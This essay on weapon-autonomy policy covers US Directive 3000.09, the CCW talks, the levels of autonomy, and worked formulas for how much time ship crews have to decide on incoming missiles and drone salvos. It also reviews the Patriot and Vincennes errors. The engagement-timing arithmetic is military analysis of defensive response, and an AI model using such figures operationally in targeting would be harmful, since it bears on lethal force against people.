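# Restrictive defaults on weapon autonomy and exceptions for military speed

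## Weapon autonomy and the idea of a default with exceptions

Weapon autonomy is the degree to which a weapon carries out the steps of an attack without a person. Armed forces have used torpedoes and missiles that steer themselves to a target since the 1940s, and governments now have to decide how much more autonomy to allow. One option is to set a low level of autonomy as the default for all weapons and allow more only under stated exceptions. Speed is the usual reason for such exceptions, since some attacks arrive faster than a person can respond.

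States discuss weapon autonomy mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they gave their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) two years to draft an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

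The United States has the oldest national policy on weapon autonomy. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), replaced one from 2012. It requires designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to give some autonomous weapons an extra review, but it prohibits none of them.

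### One engagement, step by step

The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from detecting a target to assessing the strike. Suppose an anti-ship missile is flying toward a warship. The ship's radar detects an object. Software joins successive radar returns into a track, which gives the object's course and speed, and compares the track with known types to identify the object as, for example, a missile, a friendly aircraft or an airliner. The next step is selection, the decision to strike this object. The ship then fires at a moment a computer has calculated, and the gun or interceptor corrects its aim as the target moves. Finally, a person or a machine assesses the result, and if the missile is still flying, the sequence starts again.

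A machine can do all of these steps, and it is allowed to do nearly all of them even at the most cautious level defined in the US directive. At that level, software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. The operator must still decide which individual targets, or which specific group of targets, to engage, so the argument about autonomous weapons is mostly about target selection.

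*Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), given to treaty delegates by a speaker from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a self-driving car to show how a human and a machine can divide tasks. The car stops, changes lanes and perhaps even picks the route, but a human chooses the destination. The task matters much more than how clever the machine is. A mine is about as simple as a toaster, but people worry about mines because of the task they perform.

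The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, describes in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* how a weapon selects its own target. The weapon compares its sensor data with a generalised "target profile", such as the emissions of a certain kind of radar, and strikes if they match. The user does not choose, or even know, which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

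### Three levels of autonomy

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a small drone that circles until it dives on a target and explodes). According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators of earlier versions did most of the flying and gave up control at the final dive, and the guidance system could keep pursuing the chosen target if the data link failed. In the US directive, a "specific group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The operator does not need to be able to recall the weapon. Many homing missiles cannot be recalled after launch but still count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target first.

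An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone arguably met this definition in the early 1990s. It can loiter over an area for several hours and destroy the enemy radars it finds there (Klare, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, 2019). Russia deployed a more recent example, the V2U loitering munition, in February 2025. It can operate where jamming has cut off radio control, and it can reportedly use AI to choose and attack targets without an operator.

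An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system has an operator who watches it and can stop an engagement. The standard example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships at close range. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls it directly. When more threats come in than a person can track and engage, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun engages them by itself, faster than a human could. This makes the Phalanx an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Klare uses the term only for weapons that go out and search for targets, which excludes the Phalanx.

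Much of the public debate instead describes autonomy in terms of a "loop". When a human is in the loop, the machine waits for a person to act before it continues, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous level. When a human is on the loop, the machine does not wait but the person can intervene, as with Phalanx in automatic mode. When a human is out of the loop, the person cannot intervene. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, would drop these phrases. He thinks they suggest continuous human oversight of each weapon, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have, and the directive does not require a human in the loop.

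A weapon's level of autonomy often depends as much on how it is used as on its hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, so in practice the Altius reportedly works as a semi-autonomous weapon. A dispute about the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya also concerns how the weapon was used. The manufacturer says that a human operator performs its strikes, but a 2021 UN report described attacks made without a data link on convoys and retreating fighters, and some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Inspecting the drones alone could not settle either case, so a rule on autonomy also has to cover operating modes and orders.

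### The legal duties that apply to every weapon

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan and order attacks, whatever weapon they use. The duty of distinction requires them to tell civilians from combatants and to attack only combatants and military objectives. The Guide to Humanitarian Law defines an object as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The duty of precaution requires commanders to take care to spare civilians by checking what the target is, choosing means that do less harm, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different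 from what they believed. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* traces this duty to Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

An officer who approves a shot at one identified missile or truck can apply all three duties to that object, but an officer who activates a weapon with a target profile has to apply them in advance to anything that may match the profile while the weapon is searching. The ICRC (2026) holds that the duties presuppose human judgement about the specific context. Horowitz answers that this judgement comes earlier, when a commander authorises force and an operator launches the weapon, and that both remain accountable for what follows. The strength of that answer depends on how much can change between launch and impact, which is very little in a few seconds over open sea but a great deal in several hours in a town.

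Many states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. The US government has opposed that phrase because, Horowitz writes, it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons lack. The US standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", varies with the circumstances and has also lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out.

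### A default and its exceptions

A restrictive default limits every weapon to one level of autonomy, for example semi-autonomous, unless an exception applies. Exceptions can be standing or case-by-case. A standing exception is part of the rule and allows any weapon of a stated class, in a stated use, to exceed the default without separate permission. Close defence of ships against missiles is the obvious candidate. An authority grants a case-by-case exception to one named system or use, on application and usually for a limited time. A navy that wanted to send Harpy-like drones against coastal radars would have to apply for one.

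The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive was laid out as a default with exceptions, but it did not ban the weapons outside its exceptions. It listed uses that were permitted in advance and required senior officials to approve any others. For instance, supervised autonomous weapons could defend crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks (more threats at once than a defender can handle one by one), provided that they did not select humans as targets. The 2023 version keeps this arrangement, with a somewhat different list. Officials check a weapon against requirements that, by Horowitz's account, any weapon should be able to meet, and the directive contains no presumption against weapons that select their own targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. This waiver skips a check rather than permitting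 something the rule otherwise forbids, as a case-by-case exception would.

People confuse the two often enough to affect policy. Horowitz recalls that before the 2023 revision, many inside the Pentagon believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to imagine a secret stockpile of them. The directive may soon change again. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, but the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

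Three other kinds of regime compete with a restrictive default, and each would treat a new anti-radar drone that picks its own targets differently. Under a total ban, the drone is unlawful and no authority can grant an exception. When Klare wrote in 2019, two dozen states and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots were asking for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Supporters argued that nothing less would prevent violations of humanitarian law, and that a ban would also make unintended escalation less likely. Opponents replied that engineers could make the weapons discriminating enough to comply with the law. A ban also has to deal with Phalanx and similar systems, which at least 30 countries had by 2015. Its drafters can define "fully autonomous" to exclude these systems, as Klare's usage does, but this creates a standing exception that fewer people will notice because it is inside a definition.

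A permissive rule with a list of prohibitions reverses the restrictive default, making a weapon lawful unless it is on the list. The ICRC's proposal is of this kind, but with heavy conditions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) calls for an instrument that prohibits unacceptable systems and restricts the others. For the systems that remain lawful, the ICRC (2022) wants effective human supervision and limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use (for instance, only where no civilians are present). Those conditions closely resemble the terms of a careful standing exception, and the two designs might have the same effect on a ship's missile defence. They differ in how they treat a weapon that nobody foresaw. The permissive rule allows it, subject to the general limits, until states agree to add it to the list, whereas the restrictive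 default prohibits it until someone makes the case for it. Under a consensus procedure, that difference could last for years.

The last alternative is to add no new law. Russia argued at the November 2026 conference that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Whether the drone may be used would then depend on how its owner interprets the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Most participating governments objected that the people who wrote those rules did not have automated targeting in mind.

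### Why armed forces want more autonomy

Requests for exceptions tend to cite speed, but three separate needs hide behind the word, and they call for different exceptions.

Lost communications have little to do with speed. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and radio works badly under water, so a person with plenty of time to decide may still be unable to send the weapon an order. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile in jammed airspace. A commander authorises the attack and a pilot launches the missile, which then finds a target using its own image recognition, and nobody can overrule it. Only some missions without a good link need this autonomy, though. The CNAS speaker noted that an uncrewed vehicle without any link can still carry out surveillance or strike fixed targets that people approved beforehand, and that a connection no better than a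 1990s dial-up modem is enough for a person to authorise a new target. The remaining cases are hunting moving targets without any link and self-defence by a vehicle that is out of contact. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and onboard software could complete the attack if the signal dropped. This kept the operation close to the semi-autonomous level despite the jamming.

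A second need is to speed up the overall pace of operations, so that a force can find targets, decide and strike faster than the enemy across a whole campaign. Much of this work happens outside the weapon. Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems digest incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. In the war in Iran, AI has already automated or advised on steps before and after the aiming and firing. A staff can speed up all of these steps while every missile it fires stays semi-autonomous, so a limit on weapon autonomy would barely slow them. The limit is harder to maintain when one operator controls many drones, as in the teams Anduril advertises. An operator with dozens of drones becomes the bottleneck if each target needs approval. The delay then leads to missed targets, which is a real military loss, but it seldom leads to the loss of the operator's own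 ship.

A defender who approves each shot by hand may not have time to stop an incoming rocket or missile. The supervised defences that 30 countries held in 2015 were meant for such attacks. CNAS described limits on them that make an exception easier to justify: they protected fixed installations or vehicles with people on board, an operator supervised them, and the crew could reach the machine and physically disable it if it ignored commands.

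The CNAS speaker also named the fear that a rival will develop autonomous weapons first, a motive not tied to any particular engagement. No state had then said that it was building such weapons, but the speaker thought that suspicion alone could start a race. Klare quotes a 2018 passage in which the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, wrote that enemy systems might compel the US military to develop fully autonomous weapons. This fear can accompany any of the three needs, and it is hard to write into an exception because a rival's progress has no natural limit of place, target or time.

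## Working out how much time an engagement leaves for a human decision

When a navy asks for an exception on grounds of speed, anyone can check the claim with five numbers: how far away the ship can detect the threat, how fast the threat flies, how long the software needs to form a track, how fast the interceptor flies, and how far from the ship the interception has to happen. These give the decision window, which is the time between a usable track and the last moment at which firing can still stop the threat. If a person can decide within the window, speed does not justify an exception. Claims about jamming or the overall pace of a campaign need other evidence.

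### The decision window

Call the detection range Rd, the threat's speed v and the tracking time t. Rf is the threat's distance from the ship at the last useful moment to fire. The threat takes (Rd − Rf)/v seconds to fly from the first distance to the second, and t of those seconds go by before the crew has a track to judge. The window W is what remains:

W = (Rd − Rf)/v − t

The ship has to fire while the threat is still well beyond the interception point, because the threat keeps coming while the interceptor flies out. An interceptor with speed u needs Ri/u seconds to reach an interception range Ri, and in that time the threat covers v × Ri/u. Therefore

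Rf = Ri(1 + v/u)

In an illustrative example, a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea and an incoming missile flies 5 metres above the water. The earth's curve hides the missile until it is about 27.6 km away. A common rule of thumb gives this distance in kilometres as 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres. The software needs 8 seconds to form a track, and the interceptor flies at 900 metres per second and has to hit the missile 5 km from the ship.

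If a missile flies at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the ship must fire by the time the missile is 6.7 km away. The missile takes 70 seconds to reach that point, and tracking uses 8 of them, so the crew has about 62 seconds to decide. If the missile flies at 900 m/s, the ship must fire by the time it is 10 km away, and the crew has about 12 seconds. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the window to about a fifth because tracking still takes 8 seconds and the ship must fire while the missile is farther away. Real windows would be somewhat shorter, because interceptors need time to accelerate and missiles may weave.

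At a missile speed of about 1,670 m/s, nearly five times the speed of sound, this example leaves no time for a decision. A faster missile gets through whether a person or a computer decides, because tracking and the interceptor's flight use up all the time. Isegoria's *They both fly low and move fast* quotes a US Navy warning that low-flying missiles may leave as little as 10 seconds between crossing the ship's radar horizon and impact. A ship that takes 8 of those seconds to establish a track needs better sensors, because firing automatically in the remaining 2 seconds would not save it.

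### How long a person needs

The US Navy's recent fighting in the Red Sea gives a rough idea of how quickly people can make an engagement decision. The Houthis, a Yemeni militia, were firing ballistic missiles at ships, and the missiles travelled at about 3,000 miles an hour. Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason told the CBS programme 60 Minutes in February 2024 that the crew could see these missiles one to two minutes out, which gave the captain 9 to 15 seconds to decide. According to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, four American warships had by then shot down more than a dozen of them.

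Those seconds cover only the captain's own choice, after a trained crew has done the sorting. They are also a commander's estimate, and the judgement was probably easy, since few civilian objects look like a ballistic missile rising from Yemen. An aircraft near a commercial air route is much harder to judge. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise studies of how experienced US Navy air-defence personnel assess such tracks. The studies identified 18 cues, of which a person typically used 6 to 13. Six mattered most: where the aircraft came from, its response to an electronic identification query, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from an air lane, and radar emissions. People started with a guess, such as "airliner", and compared the cues with it. In Liebhaber and Feher's resulting model, an officer stops after the six main cues if they all fit and checks others if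 one does not, so a suspicious track takes longer to judge than a clear one.

More time does not guarantee a better answer. The people in these studies kept their first guess when the data conflicted with it, and often explained the conflict away. The crew of the American frigate Stark, which two Iraqi missiles hit in 1987, had fairly long to react by the standards of this example, but did not recognise the threat. War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning* puts the missiles' flight over the last 20 nautical miles at almost two minutes.

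*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The figure comes mostly from studies of drivers who take back control of automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot build even minimal awareness of the situation, and the benefit of extra time levels off after about seven. A driver watching a road is only loosely comparable to an officer watching radar tracks. ARI exempts the interception of incoming munitions and would apply the minimum to attacks on people and on platforms such as boats, where the defender usually has longer to decide.

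Better measurements are scarce. Iversen and DiVita (2019), working at a US Navy laboratory, reported in *Modeling of Cognitive Loading aboard Naval Surface Combatants* that fleet exercises had no infrastructure for recording human performance and that the navy relied on experts' "guesstimates" of how long tasks take. A study of how crews cope as threats multiply would need tens to hundreds of data points, but exercises supplied one or two a year.

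Ten seconds is a fair working figure for an experienced person deciding about one clear track. If the decision takes that long, autonomy would help in the example only against missiles flying between about 960 and 1,670 m/s, because a person has time to respond to slower ones and even the machine is too slow for faster ones. Existing weapons roughly follow this logic. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* surveyed 154 systems with automated targeting functions and found 49 that could engage without an operator, mainly close defences that switch to this mode when people would be too slow.

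### Several threats at once

A crew that can handle one missile may fail against ten. If m operators work in parallel and each needs h seconds per decision, they can clear about mW/h targets in a window of W seconds. The table applies this to the example, assuming one operator who takes 10 seconds per target and two drone speeds.

| Illustrative threat | Speed | Last useful distance to fire | Decision window | Targets one operator can clear |
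|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 50 m/s | 5.3 km | 438 s | 43 |
| Jet drone | 150 m/s | 5.8 km | 137 s | 13 |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 6.7 km | 62 s | 6 |
| Supersonic missile | 900 m/s | 10 km | 12 s | 1 |

Four operators could clear 24 subsonic missiles or 4 supersonic ones if they never judge the same track twice. The formula is wrong when a single decision takes longer than the window. If each decision takes 15 seconds, the formula gives three supersonic missiles cleared by four operators in 12 seconds, but none of the operators would have finished even one decision. Adding operators increases the number of missiles they can clear only if each decision fits within the window.

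The formula also describes the worst case, in which all the threats appear at once. If supersonic missiles arrive evenly over a minute, the same operator can clear about seven instead of one. Attacks reported as large may be spread out over much longer. Task & Purpose describes a Houthi attack in December 2023 that involved twelve drones, three anti-ship ballistic missiles and two cruise missiles over ten hours, or one threat every 35 minutes on average. Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* noted in early 2024 that most interceptions in the Red Sea involved one or two targets at a time, and quoted an analyst who thought it remained to be seen how crews would handle salvos. Iversen and DiVita found that the navy's exercises also tested crews against one or two realistic threats, not salvos of five or six.

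The attacks in the war between Russia and Ukraine are far larger. Russia reported 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night in mid-November 2026, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026), and 1,246 on a night later that month, according to CBS News' *At least 10 reported killed across Ukraine* (2026). The drones in the first attack came down over 16 regions, according to Bishnu J's *Ukraine launches record drone barrage on Russia, Moscow says 1,336 drones intercepted* (2026). If that attack lasted eight hours, each region faced about ten drones an hour on average, well within what one operator in the table could approve. But attackers bunch their drones to prevent such an even spread, so the relevant number is how many drones one crew faced within one window, which nightly totals do not give.

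Attacking drones are getting faster as well as more numerous. According to the Ukrainian air force's count, reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with missiles and 172 drones* (2026), 137 of the 172 drones used on the night of 7 November had jet engines, and the defenders stopped 149 drones and four missiles. Under the table's assumptions, switching from propellers to jets cuts the window by about two thirds. The count does not show why the other 23 drones escaped. Possible causes include slow approvals, a shortage of interceptors, gaps in radar cover and missed shots. Of these, automatic firing would fix only slow approvals.

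### Getting more time without an exception

An armed force can change every number in the formula to some degree, so a short window does not by itself prove that the force needs autonomy.

**Earlier sensing** offers the largest gain. CIMSEC (2024), a naval strategy forum, notes that missiles flying at 600 miles an hour take 30 minutes to cover 300 miles. The ship in the example would detect them less than two minutes before they arrived. A stronger radar on the same mast would help against high-flying threats such as ballistic missiles, but not against missiles that skim the sea, because the earth's curve would still hide them. European Security & Defence reports Raytheon's claim that its new radar for US destroyers can detect objects "half the size at twice the distance". Doubling the detection range more than doubles the time left for a human decision.

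A navy has to raise its radar to detect sea-skimming missiles earlier, and the US Navy has named long-endurance drones as the obvious candidates to carry one. A radar at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 km for the missile in the example, which lengthens the window against the 900 m/s version from 12 seconds to about four minutes. The gain would be smaller if the radar could not detect a small missile at that distance, and the navy would have to keep drones in the air day and night. Crews may also get a warning before the launch. Rear Admiral Mark Miguez told 60 Minutes that a Houthi surveillance drone often appeared five or ten minutes before an attack, which gives a crew time to identify nearby civilian traffic.

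**More operators and better displays** raise m and lower h. Iversen and DiVita describe an officer in charge of "fighting the ship" who follows one proprietary terminal, an audio handset, a chat program, several web sessions and a radio channel, none of them connected. Some of the slowness people attribute to human judgement comes from this equipment. For counter-drone crews, *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* proposes compact bundles of evidence for each track, a single action to call up a sensor view, and displays that remove clutter when tracks multiply. Crews would have to test how many seconds these designs save.

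Software can also recommend an option for the operator to choose. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment called DASH 2, programs matched weapons to targets in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. With a recommendation in hand, the operator only has to accept or reject it, but is also more tempted to accept it without reading it.

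Sometimes the chain of command causes the delay. In the 1991 Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile that was heading for allied ships. According to the official dispatch in The Gazette, the crew detected the missile 21 miles away, assessed it and fired in less than a minute. At 300 m/s, a missile covers that distance in just under two minutes. Defense Media Network reports that radar operators and the area command had first exchanged information for nearly a minute, and that the missile was destroyed with seconds to spare. A standing order that let the ship's own officers decide would have saved much of that time and kept the decision with people.

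**Approving a group of targets** replaces many decisions with one. Suppose six supersonic missiles appear together. One operator would need 60 seconds to approve each engagement separately, but a single ten-second decision to engage "these six tracks" fits into the 12-second window. Under the US definitions the weapon stays semi-autonomous, because a person has selected a specific group. The approval must not extend to a seventh track that appears later, because the operator would then in effect have switched on an autonomous mode. Group approval is also only as reliable as the check that all six tracks are missiles.

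**Holding fire until the last safe moment** lengthens the window by letting the threat come closer, but it gives up the chance of a second shot. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* quotes officials as saying that American destroyers in the Red Sea had usually intercepted missiles at eight miles or more. If the commander of the ship in the example requires interception at least 13 km away (about eight miles), the window against the subsonic missile drops from 62 seconds to 26, and the window against the supersonic one disappears. At 2 km, the windows would be 75 and 18 seconds. A commander may have excellent reasons to prefer the longer range, but the decision time is then short partly by choice, and anyone requesting an exception should say so.

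In January 2024 the USS Gravely's Phalanx gun destroyed a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of around 1,100 km/h for such missiles, which would put this one about five seconds away. The distance alone doesn't show how long the crew had to respond, though people cite the incident as evidence of how little time crews have. A missile at that speed would take about 85 seconds to fly from the example's radar horizon to the point of interception, and the navy has not explained when the Gravely detected this one or why it came so close.

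The computer could be set to fire at the last moment unless someone objects. This gives the person the whole window to think, but the weapon no longer needs a human decision to engage. That makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which would require an exception under a semi-autonomous default. The case for an exception is strongest when several fast missiles come in low, no aircraft or other ship can detect them earlier, and civilian traffic is absent or easy to tell apart from the threat.

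### When jamming cuts the link

Much of the evidence people cite from Ukraine for autonomous weapons concerns radio links. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that favours faster adoption of autonomy, calls the link to the operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. When jamming, terrain or distance breaks it, most drones crash or drift off course. The relevant questions here are whether a person can select the target before the link fails and whether the selection is still valid when the weapon arrives, not how long the decision window is.

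Terminal guidance meets both conditions in most cases. A pilot picks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone on it through the last stretch, where jamming tends to be worst. According to CSIS, such target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine. Operation Spiderweb used the same method over a much greater distance. Just Security reports that the drones could use image recognition to identify and prioritise targets on the airfields. If the software only ranked aircraft within a group the operator had chosen, a semi-autonomous default would have allowed the raid.

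Moving targets are harder because they can travel a long way between the human decision and the strike. In ten seconds of terminal guidance, a tank driving at 30 km/h moves about 80 metres, so the drone is almost certainly still looking at the tank the pilot chose. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and at the same speed each could be anywhere within 10 km. If the swarm searches that area for tanks that might have belonged to the formation, the machine is selecting the targets, regardless of the original order. An army that wants this ability in jammed areas has a real case for an exception, but the case rests on lost communications rather than speed. The exception's limits should concern the search area, the time since a human last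 saw the targets, and the presence of civilians.

Russia's V2U drone is the nearest thing to a test of weapons that go further, but it is a poor one. CSIS writes both that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements might be true if the V2U is autonomous only under some conditions. Neither CSIS nor Just Security gives its hit rate, a count of mistaken attacks, or a comparison with drones that use terminal guidance. The V2U is evidence that a state was willing to deploy such a weapon in a jammed environment, but it is unknown whether choosing its own targets made the drone more effective.

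### Whether a faster pace wins battles

The broadest argument for autonomy is that the faster side will win. The Cipher Brief's *Legal Limbo Leaves Killer Robots Off-Leash* already asserted in 2017 that decisions at machine speed would give states "a clear tactical advantage on the battlefield". CSIS makes a similar claim about the software that connects drones, sensors and commanders: "Whoever has the better glue wins more engagements, faster." Ukraine's version, Delta, merges reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians into one picture. Russian military theorists regard it as a Ukrainian advantage, and Russia is building its own.

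That is decent evidence that Delta is useful, but much weaker evidence that striking faster helps, because a unit with Delta also knows more, wastes fewer drones and is less likely to hit its own side. Isolating the effect of speed would require comparing losses or ground gained among similar units that strike at different speeds, which CSIS does not do.

Experiments have measured speed more carefully, but not victory. In DASH 3, a simulated battle in 2025 with American, Canadian and British operators, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable. AI systems took less than a minute, and up to 97% of their courses of action were viable, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). This is a large improvement in staff work, and people still made the final decisions.

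Suppose a commander needs ten seconds to approve a plan. Machine planning cuts the cycle from over 19 minutes to about 70 seconds, and removing the commander would save only ten seconds more, so a restrictive default that requires approval still allows nearly all of the gain. But if planning falls to ten seconds, as weapon matching did in DASH 2, approval will take up half of the cycle and pressure to drop it will grow.

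Some operations have succeeded without relying much on fast decisions. In Operation Midnight Hammer, the American attack on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs in about 25 minutes, and Iran's fighters never took off. RUSI, a London defence institute, argues that the decisive choices came years earlier, in the design of the weapon and the mission. One raid on fixed targets cannot settle how much speed matters against an army that moves and shoots back, but it shows that surprise and preparation can have the effects that people credit to speed.

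A shortage of people is sometimes mistaken for a need for speed. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single strike by a small piloted drone: a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Automating flight and navigation would free most of them and still leave the decision to the commander. ZME Science describes a study for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which one operator supervised a swarm of more than 100 robots with only brief moments of overload. However, approving a hundred strikes is harder than supervising robots, and the saturation formula would apply to those approvals as it does to a ship's crew.

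The most serious version of the argument concerns defence. Robert Bunker, a researcher at the US Army War College, told The Cipher Brief that even a human who only supervises will be too slow against attacks coordinated by offensive AI systems. In such an attack, more threats would appear at once and from more directions. A defender can test that prediction by putting the expected number and spacing of the threats into the saturation formula, and can then ask for an exception for that attack rather than for faster operations in general.

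## Weighing the errors and escalation that come with machine speed

Automatic firing can save a ship that has only seconds to respond, but it also removes the time in which someone might notice a mistake. The best-documented mistakes come from air defence, where armed forces have had automatic modes since the 1980s.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's mobile system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with Army air defences for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly and civilian aircraft, and the Army at first told crews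 not to use the automatic mode. It changed its mind after Patriots fired automatically at Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were used mainly to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 22 or 23 March (American and British accounts differ), a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that British investigators suspected a power failure in the equipment that identifies the jet to friendly forces, although it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working. The battery was in "autonomous mode", meaning here that it was operating without its usual communications. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. The American investigation, summarised in DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*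 (2004), concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British report listed those rules, the classification criteria, the firing doctrine and the training among the causes.

Commanders then wanted to check again before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, where they could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to make their launchers ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot was killed.

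A rule requiring human approval would have affected the two cases differently. It would not have saved the Tornado unless the crew had also had better information, because the crew did decide to fire. The batteries fired at the F/A-18 without anyone deciding to. In semi-automatic mode, they would have waited for authorisation, as the commanders thought they had arranged.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas and almost certainly stopped every one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The two aircraft lost represent about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements because there were so few real missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft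 would have accounted for about 0.2% of the engagements. The board therefore thought that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq, and it recommended giving operators more control.

The crews were poorly prepared to catch the mistakes. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that operators had trained mostly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Hawley adds that the Army had taught crews to trust the system and drilled them in set procedures. A general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The rules already required "positive human control", but in practice having a person at the console often satisfied them. The Army later changed its training,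 but similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

The response to the shootdowns also weakened missile defence. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the Patriots were effectively out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at them.

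### The USS Vincennes in 1988

In the Vincennes case, people misread information that the machine had recorded correctly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. A sailor picked up an identification code associated with military aircraft, and the crew came to believe the airliner was an F-14 fighter. The crew radioed warnings and got no answer. Crew members then told the captain the aircraft was descending towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

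The US military's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, later found from data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system, that the aircraft had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. The military code had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The investigators thought that stress had led crew members to fit the data to the attack they expected. Officers in the Navy's later studies similarly explained away cues that contradicted their first guess.

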